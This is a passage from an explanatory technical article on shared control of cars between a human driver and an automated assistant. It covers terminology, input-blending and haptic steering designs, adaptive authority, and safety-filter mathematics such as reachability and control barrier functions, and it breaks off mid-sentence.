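# Shared control between a human driver and an automated system: corrective actions, models of the driver, and responsibility for the outcome

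## What it means to share control of a car

In a car with shared control, a human driver and an automated system (the assistant) work on the same driving task at the same time, and both affect how the car moves. For instance, the assistant may apply its own force to the steering wheel while the driver turns it. The assistant can add to the driver's input, limit it or replace it. Any change it makes to the driver's command is a corrective action. Many cars already take simple corrective actions, such as tugging on the wheel when the car nears a lane line. Researchers and carmakers envision more ambitious versions, in which the assistant monitors the whole road and steps in, firmly if necessary, when the driver is about to crash.

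Either such an assistant or the driver can be wrong. The hard cases are conflicts between them that must be resolved in a second or two.

### Sharing, trading and supervising

The vocabulary of shared control predates automated cars. It comes from work on remote robots, where a person often could not direct every movement because signals took too long or the view was too poor. In 1967 the engineers Ferrell and Sheridan described supervisory control, in which a human sets intermediate goals and a machine pursues them by its own means. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where systems observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the commands to fit it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a distinction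 that engineers still use. Human and computer share control when both are "active at the same time", and trade it when "at one time the computer is active, at another the human is".

A single journey with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a set gap to the car in front, can involve both supervisory and traded control. While the system runs, it works the throttle and brakes, and the driver has a supervisory role, which includes picking the gap with a button. When the driver brakes, the system switches off and control of the speed passes to the driver. "Traded control" refers to this kind of handover between the two.

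Authors have not kept to these meanings. Hagenow and colleagues, who reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, gave up on distinguishing "shared control" from "shared autonomy". *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) swaps the 1978 definitions. It also counts a division of labour as sharing, with the driver steering while the machine controls the speed. According to *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020), most researchers would call that cooperation and reserve "shared" for two parties working on the same task.

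The most careful attempt to define shared control is *A topology of shared control systems* (2018), by Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, who work in several fields and kept running into confusion about what the term covers. Under their definition, the driver and the assistant must act together continuously on one task, which rules out taking turns. Both must perceive and act, which rules out warnings, because a buzzer that sounds when the car leaves its lane informs the driver but doesn't move the car. Each must also be able to do the task alone in ideal circumstances.

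That last requirement is debatable. Abbink and colleagues use it to exclude electronic stability control when it does what no driver could, such as braking a single wheel to stop a skid. The exclusion makes sense for someone studying how two partners communicate, since they have little to communicate about a task that only one of them can do. But it is too broad for someone asking who caused a crash, because a system that brakes one wheel changes the car's path whether or not the driver could have done the same.

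### Where familiar systems fall

The best-known classification of car automation, published by the engineering standards body SAE International, is of limited help here. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The most important division for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a human must supervise, even when the car controls both its steering and its speed. From Level 3, the system performs the complete driving task, though at Level 3 the human must still take over when prompted.

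SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) covers only systems that do part or all of the driving "on a sustained basis". Stability control, automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance fall outside its levels because they provide "momentary intervention during potentially hazardous situations" and do not change the driver's role. Most systems that correct a driver therefore have no level. One example is Guardian, Toyota's project for an assistant that corrects the driver. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*, Ryan Eustice of Toyota Research Institute said in 2018 that Guardian "doesn't really map onto the SAE definition", since the levels are about relieving the driver of the task.

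Systems that share control of a car can be compared by who acts and when. Lane keeping assistance is the nearest thing to shared control in ordinary cars. The driver and the system turn the same wheel, and the driver can feel the system's push and resist it. In emergency braking, the system brakes briefly and hard because a collision looks imminent, while the driver continues to steer. This is a corrective action but hardly continuous shared control. Stability control is also corrective, but the driver may never notice it.

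Supervised highway driving is traded control rather than shared control. A Level 2 system can steer and hold its speed for minutes at a stretch while the driver watches. Marcano and colleagues class commercial autopilots as traded control for that reason, and Abbink and colleagues do the same for the cars that the media call "self-driving".

### Who drives and who corrects

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a study of how people judge crashes, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) distinguish a primary driver, who drives, from a secondary driver, who monitors and intervenes when the primary driver errs. The human can be either.

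Guardian makes the human the primary driver. The fullest statement of the idea is *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), a speech by the chief executive of Toyota Research Institute. Pratt said the driver is in control at all times except when Guardian anticipates a crash, alerts the driver and makes a corrective response. His model was the fighter jet, in which the pilot moves the stick and a flight control system turns that intent into movements that keep the aircraft within safe limits. In a car with this "blended envelope control", the driver would feel fully in control until the car neared the edge of the safe region, where the system would start to nudge it back without a switch from one controller to the other. Eustice conceded that this is much harder on the ground than in the air, because the edge of the safe region depends on where other cars and pedestrians are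 about to go.

Pratt also showed a demonstration in which a car pops out from behind a row of parked vehicles, too suddenly for braking in the lane to help. Guardian alerts the driver, swerves into the next lane, which is clear only for a moment, and returns to the original lane to avoid an obstruction ahead. The developer staged this demonstration at a trade fair, on a course it had arranged. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*, an undated article, describes a system that the institute is still refining. Guardian also shares technology with Chauffeur, Toyota Research Institute's project for cars in which everyone is a passenger. The two have run on the same sensors and cameras.

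Tesla's Autopilot reversed the roles. It combined cruise control with Autosteer, which read the lane markings and kept the car centred, as Jacobs explains in *Tesla is making drivers pay monthly for features the car already has*. The driver had to stay alert, with hands on the wheel, ready to intervene. That is Level 2, although Awad and colleagues put it at Level 3 in their chart. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Suddenly Removed A Major Feature From Model Y And Model 3*. Its replacement, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles city streets, and the driver still has to monitor it.

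A driver misled by a system's name into believing that the car drives itself may stop supervising it, which is the one job this arrangement leaves to a human. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department found Tesla's use of both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading. Tesla has since dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). In Europe, it now sells Full Self-Driving as Tesla Assisted Driving after objections from Germany, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

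Strictly speaking, Guardian is shared control and Autopilot is traded control under supervision. They belong in the same discussion because in both, one party drives and the other has to notice and correct mistakes in time. Human monitors get bored. Eustice worried that people build up "over-trust" and "mentally zone out", and the same article mentions the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a backup driver aboard. Machine monitors avoid this problem, but they have to infer what the driver is trying to do from a few hand and foot movements.

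Abbink and colleagues think shared control is safer where conditions can change quickly in ways the designers didn't foresee, and that trading control is fine where the driver has ample time to get back into the task. This position is reasonable, but they admit that it lacks solid evidence, because researchers, including themselves, had mostly tested shared control in the conditions they had built it for.

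Toyota plans to sell a supervised driving system from 2028 under the label "Level 2++", which does not exist on SAE's scale, according to Clubic's *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*. An AI will drive the car, and rules that engineers have written in advance will be able to block unexpected behaviour by the AI. The human will supervise both the AI and the program that checks it.

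### Bad and missed interventions

The secondary driver, who monitors the primary driver, can fail in two ways. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is doing the right thing and the secondary driver overrides it and causes harm. In a missed intervention, the primary driver makes an error and the secondary driver fails to correct it. Awad and colleagues built both cases from one scene with a pedestrian. In the bad intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. In the missed intervention, the primary driver is heading towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve away.

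A bad intervention therefore involves one mistake and a missed intervention involves two, which matters when people assign blame. The first fatal Autopilot crash, in May 2016, was a missed intervention. A tractor-trailer turned left across the Tesla's path, and Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver detected its white side against the bright sky. Neither braked, and the crash killed the driver.

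Designers cannot eliminate both kinds of failure. An assistant that resists whenever there is a slight chance of driver error will catch more errors but also overrule more good decisions. If it resists only when an error is nearly certain, it will overrule fewer good decisions but sometimes act too late. Better sensors reduce this trade-off but don't remove it, because the assistant still has to infer what the driver has seen. Some failures fit neither definition, such as when the driver errs and the assistant responds with a manoeuvre that makes things worse.

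### A dark object in the road

A car travels at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) in the right lane. A dark object lies 50 metres ahead, two seconds away. The assistant's sensors do not recognise the object, which might be a chunk of truck tyre or a patch of fresh tar. The driver steers left across the lane line. The assistant must decide whether the driver is drifting, changing lanes or avoiding the object, and whether to resist the steering.

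To stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v*, a car must decelerate at *v*²/2*d*. At 25 m/s with 50 metres available, that is 6.25 m/s² if the brakes act immediately, which is hard braking. After half a second's delay only 37.5 metres remain, and the figure rises to about 8.3 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt. Steering requires less acceleration. Moving the car sideways by a distance *y* in a time *t* takes a steady lateral acceleration of 2*y*/*t*², ignoring the need to straighten up afterwards. For 2 metres in two seconds, that is a mild 1 m/s². If an assistant holds the car in its lane for the first of those seconds while it gathers evidence, the driver then needs four times the lateral acceleration, 4 m/s².

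Each interpretation of the driver's movement calls for a different response. If the driver has nodded off, the assistant needs to steer back. If the driver is changing lanes on purpose, it needs to do nothing unless another car is alongside. If the driver is avoiding the object, any resistance hinders the driver, who alone has understood the scene. Simple systems do not distinguish between these cases. Lane keeping assistance that relies only on the lane lines would push to the right in all of them, and an emergency brake that responds only to objects it recognises would do nothing.

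If the object is solid and the assistant steers the car back toward it, that is a bad intervention. If the object is tar, the driver is asleep, a car occupies the left lane and the assistant stays passive, that is a missed intervention. The assistant may have much the same data about the object and the steering in both cases. Marcano and colleagues propose that a car should obey the driver's intention whenever it does not lead to an unsafe condition. This principle is sensible but does not settle this case, because the assistant knows neither the driver's intention nor whether staying in the lane is safe.

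The roles are reversed when a supervised highway system is driving. If the system holds the lane and the driver steers, the same turn of the wheel is now the corrective action. It prevents a crash if the object is solid, but it is a bad intervention if the object is tar and the swerve hits a car alongside.

What the assistant should do depends first on its action set, the inputs available to it at that moment. It might be able to give the steering wheel only a light push that the driver can overpower, or it might control the front wheels directly, bypassing the driver's hands. The right action also depends on each party's objective. An assistant that minimises distance from the lane centre penalises every swerve, whereas one that minimises collision risk does not penalise a swerve into an empty left lane. The driver presumably wants to miss the object, and perhaps also to avoid throwing the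 passengers about.

Each party also acts on a partner model, its picture of what the other wants, believes and will do next. The assistant has to estimate whether the driver is awake and what they have seen. The driver has to interpret the assistant's push on the wheel, because they should push harder if it is clumsy lane keeping but give way if there is a car in the blind spot. Wang and colleagues list identifying the driver's state and intent, and measuring trust between the two parties, among the field's fundamental research questions.

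If the driver and the assistant still steer in opposite directions, whichever can override the other has final authority. If the car then hits the object or a car in the left lane, responsibility falls on the driver, the company that built the assistant, or both. The car's path alone is not enough to determine who is responsible, because the driver and the assistant produced it together.

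## How two inputs become one vehicle command

The front wheels of a car can point in only one direction at a time, so when the driver and the assistant both steer, a mechanism or a program has to combine their inputs into one command. The rule it follows matters mainly when the driver and the assistant disagree, because different rules can then turn the same two inputs into a command to go left, right or straight on.

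Each party's input comes from its action set, and the two sets are rarely alike. The driver can turn the wheel with any force that human arms can produce, let go of it, press either pedal or switch the system off. The assistant can do only what its motors and software allow, which may be just braking or applying a small steering torque (a twisting force on the wheel). *Haptic shared control* (2011), by Abbink, Mulder and Boer, describes an accelerator pedal that stiffens as the car closes on the one in front. The pedal can discourage the driver from speeding up, but it cannot press itself down, so it cannot drive the car.

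The driver's input is u_H (H for human) and the assistant's is u_A. *Comparison of control and cooperation frameworks for blended autonomy* (Provan and Sohége, 2018) treats the pair (u_H, u_A) as a joint action. Any input available to the driver can occur with any input available to the assistant. A combination rule converts the pair into a single vehicle command, u. This process can lose information. For example, a driver who has let go of the wheel and one who is deliberately holding it straight may both register as u_H = 0.

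### Adding, blending, replacing and dividing

In most cars a steering column links the wheel to the tyres, and torques simply add up. The driver's arms apply a torque T_H, an electric motor applies the assistant's torque T_A, and the wheel turns according to

I·α = T_H + T_A − T_R

where I is the inertia of the steering system, α is the wheel's angular acceleration and T_R is the resistance, which comes from friction and from the tyres' tendency to straighten. The driver feels the assistant's torque directly and can beat it with enough force. No program can scale down what the arms are doing, which is why Marcano and colleagues say that a weighted formula does not strictly apply to a linked wheel.

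If the driver and the assistant each supply all the torque that a curve needs, adding their torques gives the car twice that amount. Huijsing (2022), in *Haptic steering support*, encountered this problem when simulating both parties in software, and fixed it by multiplying the assistant's torque by 0.63 and the simulated driver's by 0.37. A real driver can compensate by easing off.

Steer-by-wire removes the mechanical link. A sensor reads the steering wheel, a computer sets the angle of the front wheels, and a separate motor creates whatever the driver feels. The combination rule is now a piece of software, so it can be almost anything. A common choice is weighted blending:

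u = (1 − w)u_H + w·u_A

The weight w runs from 0, where the driver has full control, to 1, where the assistant does. At values in between, the car only partly follows each of them. Marcano and colleagues find that blending reduces the driver's effort, because the driver and the assistant no longer apply opposing forces to the same wheel. However, the car may turn more or less than the driver has steered, and drivers need time to get used to this. The motor on the steering wheel therefore has to let the driver feel what the assistant is doing.

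A program can also add the two inputs and clip the sum to the steering's limits. On a scale from −1 (full right) to +1 (full left), inputs of +0.8 and +0.6 add up to +1.4, which is clipped to +1. Turning the wheel further left then has no effect. Abbink and colleagues object more fundamentally to mixing inputs this way. In their example, an autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilot keeps the stick centred, and moving the stick adds the pilot's input to the autopilot's commands. The pilot feels the autopilot's actions as disturbances to resist, and the same stick movement has different effects at different moments. This makes it hard for the pilot to know when or how to disagree with the autopilot.

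Under replacement, the vehicle command u is the assistant's input u_A while the assistant intervenes and the driver's input u_H the rest of the time. A safety filter is a form of replacement that changes the driver's input only when that input would make a crash unavoidable. With steer-by-wire, turning the wheel may suddenly have no effect, and the driver may feel nothing unless the designers have added a signal. If the steering wheel is mechanically linked to the road wheels, the motor would have to overpower the driver's arms.

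The last option is to divide the task by channel, for instance by leaving the steering to the driver and the speed to the assistant. The driver then feels an ordinary steering wheel. The two channels still affect each other, because braking and cornering use the same grip. As a rough rule, the sum of the squares of the two accelerations cannot exceed the square of the tyres' limit. Suppose that limit is 9 m/s² and the assistant, after half a second's delay, brakes at 8.3 m/s² for the dark object 50 metres ahead. That leaves the driver about 3.5 m/s² for swerving, however far they turn the wheel.

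Now suppose that the driver steers left at +0.4 and the assistant steers right at −0.6:

| Rule | Calculation | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Summing, with or without clipping | 0.4 − 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Equal blending (w = 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Replacement by the assistant | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Division by channel, driver steers | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Suppose the driver's input is 0.4 to the left and the automated system's is 0.6 to the right. Blending takes a weighted average of the two, where w is the weight on the automated system, so the car turns left if w is below 0.4 and right if it is above. With equal weights, each extra unit of steering from the driver changes the command by half a unit. If both instead act on a linked steering wheel, the inputs are torques and add up to a net torque of 0.2 to the right, which the driver can reverse by pushing harder.

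### When the average hits the object

Suppose the driver and the assistant both recognise the dark object as solid. The driver steers left at +0.5 and the assistant steers right, towards an empty shoulder, at −0.5. Either manoeuvre alone would avoid the object. Blending the two inputs equally or summing them gives zero, so the car drives straight into it.

Adjusting the weight helps little. If the car needs a command of at least 0.3 in either direction to clear the object, the blend, 0.5 − w, is too small for every weight w between 0.2 and 0.8. The safe commands form two separate groups, one on each side, and an average of one from each can fall in the gap between them. In mathematical terms, the set of safe commands is not convex, because a weighted average of two of its members can fall outside it.

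When a car could pass an obstacle on either side, the controller needs to choose a side first. Marcano and colleagues describe a steer-by-wire controller, built by Erlien and colleagues, that treats the free space on each side of the obstacle as a separate corridor. It finds the best path through each corridor and takes the one with the lower penalty. Departing from the driver's steering adds to the penalty, so if the driver has already started to go left, the controller will tend to choose the left corridor.

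Provan and Sohége compared blending with two forms of switching in a simulated double lane change. They point out that a blend always lies between the two inputs, so when these diverge, the car follows neither controller's command. Switching avoids this problem but made the steering swing rapidly from side to side. They also tried a blend in which the assistant's weight grew with the car's distance from its intended path. When the simulated driver gave no input, as if asleep, this blend did badly, probably because the car had to stray from that path before the assistant gained much influence. A blend that gave the assistant most of the weight from the start did best.

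That is weak evidence for letting assistants dominate, because the "driver" was a second control program and both programs were following the same path. The test did not include a driver who has information the assistant lacks, or a disagreement over which side to pass on. Provan and Sohége limit their conclusion to accurate assistants.

### Two springs on one wheel

Since most cars have a steering column, most of the research has focused on haptic shared control, in which the driver and the assistant push on the same wheel. Some cars on sale already allow a mild form of it. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports that lane centring from Ford and Nissan stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, whereas systems from Tesla and General Motors did not stay on at the time of the study.

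The assistant starts from a reference path, the line it is supposed to follow. In a lane keeping system built by Abbink and colleagues, it predicts where the car will be in 0.7 seconds and measures how far that is from the path. The error tells it which way the wheel should turn, and by how much. A motor then applies a guidance torque towards that target angle. In its simplest form, the torque behaves like a spring:

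T_A = K_A(θ_A − θ)

Here θ is the current angle of the wheel, θ_A is the assistant's target angle, and K_A is the spring stiffness, which Abbink and colleagues call the level of haptic authority. At zero stiffness the driver gets no assistance, and at very high stiffness the driver cannot move the wheel away from the target, so the car in effect drives itself. Abbink and colleagues want the assistant's force to stay below what a human can produce, so that the driver can always override it.

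The driver's arms are part of this loop. They too act like a spring, centred on the angle θ_H that the driver is aiming for, and the driver can change its stiffness K_H. Relaxed arms let the wheel move, while tensed arms hold it in place. Ignoring the resistance from the tyres, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel:

θ = (K_H·θ_H + K_A·θ_A) / (K_H + K_A)

Here the vehicle command is a weighted blend of the driver's and the automation's inputs, with the automation's weight given by w = K_A/(K_H + K_A). The designer sets only K_A, and the driver changes K_H by tensing or relaxing.

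A linked wheel can also steer the vehicle into an obstacle by averaging the two inputs. If the driver aims for +0.5, the assistant aims for −0.5 and both are equally stiff, the wheel stays centred. To reach the +0.3 that clears the object, the driver's arms must be at least four times as stiff as the assistant's spring. An alert driver may manage this, but it takes time. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which drivers with haptic lane guidance hit more objects placed in their path than drivers without it.

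The driver's arms also add inertia to the steering wheel. In Huijsing's simulation, the arms have an inertia of 0.064 kg·m² and the wheel only 0.005, so the same torque initially accelerates a free wheel about 14 times as fast as one the driver is holding. For this reason, some controllers include the driver's body in their predictions, such as the one in *MPC-Based Haptic Shared Steering System*, which models the driver's thinking and muscles along with the car.

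When there is an obstacle ahead, the assistant can also make the wheel less stiff around the steering angle that leads straight into it, as in a system described by Abbink and colleagues. In an emergency the stiffness can even become negative. The wheel then tends to fall away to either side, like a ball on top of a hill, and the driver has to tense up to keep steering at the obstacle. The driver chooses the side, and the assistant helps to complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner than they did without help. This solves the averaging problem only if the assistant has recognised the obstacle, which it hasn't in the running example.

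A similar idea works for ordinary lane changes. If the driver pushes against the guidance firmly enough and the road allows it, the assistant switches its reference path to the next lane. Abbink and colleagues compare the feeling to pushing the car over a small hill, and switching on the indicator makes the hill less steep.

However, *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2019) notes that force conveys only the assistant's current steering action, not what it plans to do a few seconds later. Beside the dark object, the driver would feel the push but could not tell from it why the assistant was steering. The amount of force is also hard to get right. According to *A fluid-HMI approach for Haptic Steering Shared Control for the HADRIAN Project* (Vaca-Recalde, Marcano and colleagues), weak forces fail to convey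 the message and strong ones can cause discomfort and instability.

### Designing the assistant's torque

Researchers at Delft University of Technology, including Abbink and Mulder, break the design of a haptic assistant into four choices. The first is the reference path. People usually cut bends, so an assistant that always steers toward the centre of the lane will resist drivers who are doing nothing wrong. The second is how much torque to supply in anticipation of a curve, even when the car is exactly on the path. The third is how strongly to correct errors, and the fourth is how stiff to make the wheel around its target angle.

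Leaving out the extra stiffness, the torque is

T_A = K_1·δ_ref + K_2(k_s·Δs + k_ψ·Δψ)

where δ_ref is the steering angle that the reference path calls for, Δs is the car's distance from the path and Δψ is the error in its heading. The constants set the strength of each part. The first term is the anticipatory support and the second is the correction. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, compare them to a teacher who shows you the way and a teacher who corrects each small mistake.

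The researchers tested the design on 16 drivers in a fixed simulator. The drivers first steered unaided, and the researchers fitted a reference path to their average behaviour. The drivers then drove with the new assistant, with an older one and with none, in random order. The older assistant followed the centre of the road and had no separate anticipatory torque. Each run covered 3.7 kilometres at 24 m/s, with five left and five right curves. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the driver's torque and the assistant's pointed in opposite directions.

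Conflicts were 2.3 times less frequent with the new assistant than with the old one. Drivers' average torque was 3.2 times lower than with the old assistant and 2.8 times lower than in manual driving. Yet the drivers did not rate the new assistant as significantly more useful or satisfying. The reference path matched the drivers' own paths better in right curves, but the drivers had fewer conflicts in left curves. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the path in left curves happened to start in the direction of cutting the corner, as the drivers intended, and that the drivers then accepted the rest of it.

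The new assistant differed from the old one in its path and its anticipatory torque, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate their effects. Huijsing kept the path and the error correction fixed and varied only the anticipatory torque, in six steps, at 80 km/h. Conflict was 70% lower at the highest setting than at the lowest, and steering effort at the highest setting was 81% lower than in manual driving. This time the drivers preferred more support. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) also reports this result. The remaining conflict occurred mostly at the start and end of curves.

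These are good reasons to build assistants that anticipate. But low conflict torque is a questionable measure of good cooperation, because a passive driver produces none. If the assistant supplies nearly all the torque for a curve, the driver's effort will fall. The assistant's path was also sensible in the curves these experiments tested, so the results don't show how easily drivers would have overruled a bad one.

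### Changing the weight while driving

A fixed weight or stiffness is a compromise between helping too little and interfering too much. Many designs therefore vary it, usually with the risk. A controller from Anderson and colleagues at MIT, which Marcano and colleagues describe, plans a safe path and estimates the threat from how much the car would slide sideways along it. The assistant stays out below one threshold and takes over completely above another. Between the thresholds its weight rises in proportion to the threat:

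w = (r − r_1)/(r_2 − r_1)

where r is the estimated threat and r_1 and r_2 are the two thresholds.

*Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019) describes a steering wheel whose stiffness depends on the time left before the car crosses a lane line. The wheel is easy to turn when there is plenty of time and stiffens as the time runs out. One version stiffened in both directions, and the other only towards the line. In a simulator study with 14 drivers, both versions kept safety margins similar to those of a permanently stiff wheel, with less conflict torque.

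That seems a clear improvement for lane keeping, but it could be harmful when the driver steers around the dark object. If a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane and the driver swerves with a steady sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the car reaches the line after about 1.3 seconds. The wheel would stiffen throughout the swerve, because the assistant detects only that a line is getting closer.

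The driver's condition is a more promising guide in this case. Vaca-Recalde and colleagues propose a module for older drivers that sets the assistant's authority based on signs of drowsiness and distraction, an estimate of what the driver intends, the risk of the manoeuvre and the amount of conflict at the wheel. The assistant would then firmly resist a drowsy driver who drifts left but offer little resistance to an alert one who steers left, even though an alert driver can also fail to see a car in the next lane. The proposal is an outline and does not specify how to weigh these signals against one another.

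Nguyen, Rath and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness*, base the weight on the conflict itself. Their controller multiplies the driver's torque by the assistant's and adds up the product over a short period τ:

C(τ) = ∫ T_H·T_A dt, from 0 to τ

The product is positive when the driver and the assistant push the same way and negative when they oppose each other. If C drops below a negative threshold, the controller treats this as a conflict and reduces assistance towards a minimum of 0.2, where 1 is full assistance. The threshold keeps sensor noise and brief mismatches from triggering this reduction. At other times, assistance follows a U-shaped curve based on how hard the driver is working, with more help when the driver is doing very little or far too much than in between.

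Nguyen, Rath and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with a mathematical model in place of the driver. On a winding track the car stayed within about half a metre of its intended line, and the conflict stayed just inside the limit they had set. The conflict exceeded that limit on slippery roads when the controller's model of the car was also inaccurate. The low conflict on the main test is less impressive because the simulated driver's average squared torque was only about 4% of the assistant's, which left little for the assistant to conflict with. They left obstacle avoidance for later work.

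If the driver in the running example swerves left while the assistant pushes right, this controller would soon yield to the driver, whether or not there is a car alongside. The assistant can detect the disagreement from the torques, but it needs other evidence to judge which of them is wrong.

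## When the assistant should correct the driver

An assistant can also ignore the disagreement and predict where the driver's input would take the car. If the car would stay safe, the assistant passes the input on unchanged, even if its own program would have steered differently. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that keeps the car safe. Engineers call this rule minimal intervention. It is nearly the same as Marcano and colleagues' principle that a car should obey the driver unless the result is unsafe. A computer can apply minimal intervention once a designer has defined "safe" and "smallest".

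The haptic assistants described above push against any departure from a reference path. With minimal intervention, two drivers can take a bend on quite different lines and feel no correction, as long as neither line leads off the road or into an obstacle.

### Parallel autonomy

*Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that applies minimal intervention to a car in city traffic. The team, based mainly at MIT, uses "parallel autonomy" to mean that the human drives while the automated system works in the background the whole time. Earlier controllers kept close to the driver's steering, but this one keeps close to both the steering and the acceleration, so it can brake as well as swerve.

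Ten times a second, the planner reads the driver's steering angle δ_H and acceleration a_H. It then searches for the trajectory with the lowest total cost over roughly the next nine seconds. The cost at a time t ahead is

J = β·ω(t)·J_H + (1 − ω(t))·J_T

The term J_H measures the departure from what the driver is doing now:

J_H = k_a(a − a_H)² + k_δ(δ − δ_H)²

where k_a and k_δ set how much each kind of departure counts. J_T covers the quality of the trajectory. It penalises straying from the lane centre, large control inputs and fast turning, and it rewards progress along the road. The weight ω(t) starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 within half a second. A longer version of the work, *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017), gives β as 500. The factor on J_H therefore drops from 500 at the start of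 the plan to 50 after half a second and 5 after a second. The planner follows the driver closely in the immediate future and fills in the rest with ordinary lane following, which spares it from having to predict the driver's later inputs. The car carries out only the first step of the plan before the planner starts again with fresh data.

The planner enforces safety through constraints, which it may not violate to reduce its cost function. The trajectory has to obey the car's equations of motion, stay between the road edges and respect a limit on how hard the car corners. It also has to avoid other road users. The planner represents each of them as an ellipse that the trajectory may not enter, however closely it matches the driver. The ellipse grows as the plan reaches further ahead, because a car's position in five seconds is less certain than its position in one. Its size also depends on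 the probability of collision that the designer accepts.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, with a person using a real steering wheel and pedals to turn left across traffic, merge and overtake. In 50 randomly generated scenarios (100 in the longer version of the paper), the driver deliberately gave inputs that would have caused crashes, and no collision occurred. The longer version also reports how much the planner intervened, as a percentage of the largest possible difference between the driver's inputs and the car's. Intervention averaged 23% and peaked at 71% with an aggressive driver, who accelerated into a busy intersection and later tried to ram the car in front, compared with an average of 3% and a peak of 16% with a calm driver.

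These figures fit the principle well, but the simulation gave the planner the road edges and the positions of the other vehicles, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors.

The planner also nudges the driver slightly when nothing is wrong, because J_T penalises distance from the lane centre, so its intervention is not strictly minimal. Schwarting and colleagues defend the nudges by arguing that a small early correction can make a large late one unnecessary, and that a sudden takeover may startle the driver into driving worse. They accept that an assistant could leave a competent driver alone entirely, and they defer studying how the nudges affect real drivers to later research.

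One of their tests resembles the running example. An obstacle, such as a stationary deer, suddenly appears in the car's path on a snowy race track. The planner swerves left around it but keeps accelerating until it has to brake for the next bend, because the cost function rewards progress and has no term for slowing down near obstacles. A fast, narrow miss satisfies the constraint as well as a slow, wide one, though most passengers would prefer the second.

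A more basic problem is that a plan can be safe for nine seconds and still end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable. The planner guarantees safety only up to its time horizon, and only if it finds a solution, which Schwarting and colleagues say they cannot always ensure. To rule out such plans, an assistant needs to identify the states from which the car can still avoid a crash.

### Failure sets, safe sets and values

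The state x describes everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as the car's position, speed and heading and the positions of other vehicles. The designer first specifies the failure set, which contains the states where the car has already failed, such as by touching something or leaving the road. A margin function g(x) is negative inside this set and zero or positive outside it. A common choice for g(x) is the distance to the nearest obstacle.

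The safe set contains only states from which some sequence of inputs keeps the car out of the failure set indefinitely. It therefore excludes some states that are outside the failure set. For example, a car 5 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s has not crashed yet, but neither the driver nor the assistant can prevent the crash.

The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that the car will ever have from state x onwards if the best possible controller takes over now. If V(x) is zero or more, the state is in the safe set. If it is negative, a failure is coming whatever anyone does. Where f(x, u) is the state one time step after applying the command u, V satisfies

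V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The worst margin from now on is therefore either the present one or the worst one still to come under the best choice of command. The state-action value Q(x, u) answers a narrower question, namely how small the margin will get if the car applies u for one step and the best controller takes over afterwards:

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u)) }

V measures how good a situation is, and Q measures how good an action is in that situation. An assistant can therefore use Q to evaluate the driver's input before the car carries it out.

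Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates V exactly by working backwards from the failure set over a grid of possible states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a small car on a race track, using five variables for its position, heading, speed and rate of turn. As speed rises, the safe set shrinks inwards from the track edges, since a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method becomes impractical beyond about six.

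Control barrier functions are a cheaper alternative. A barrier function h(x) is positive inside a region that the designer wants the car to stay in and zero at its edge. At every point in the region, some available command must keep h from falling too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here α is a positive constant. h can fall quickly when the car is far from the edge but cannot fall at all at the edge, where h is zero, so the car cannot cross. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) applies the same mathematics to robots walking across stepping stones. A barrier function is easy to use once found, but there is no general method for finding one, and Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that the region it protects is often smaller than the full safe set. An assistant that relies on such a function will sometimes correct a driver who was in no danger.

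### Two filters and a stopped obstacle

A last-resort filter does not change the driver's input while V is positive. When V reaches zero, it replaces the input with the command that has the highest Q. The driver therefore has as much freedom as safety allows until the filter acts, and no control while it is acting.

A smoother filter looks at every step for the command closest to the driver's input u_H that satisfies

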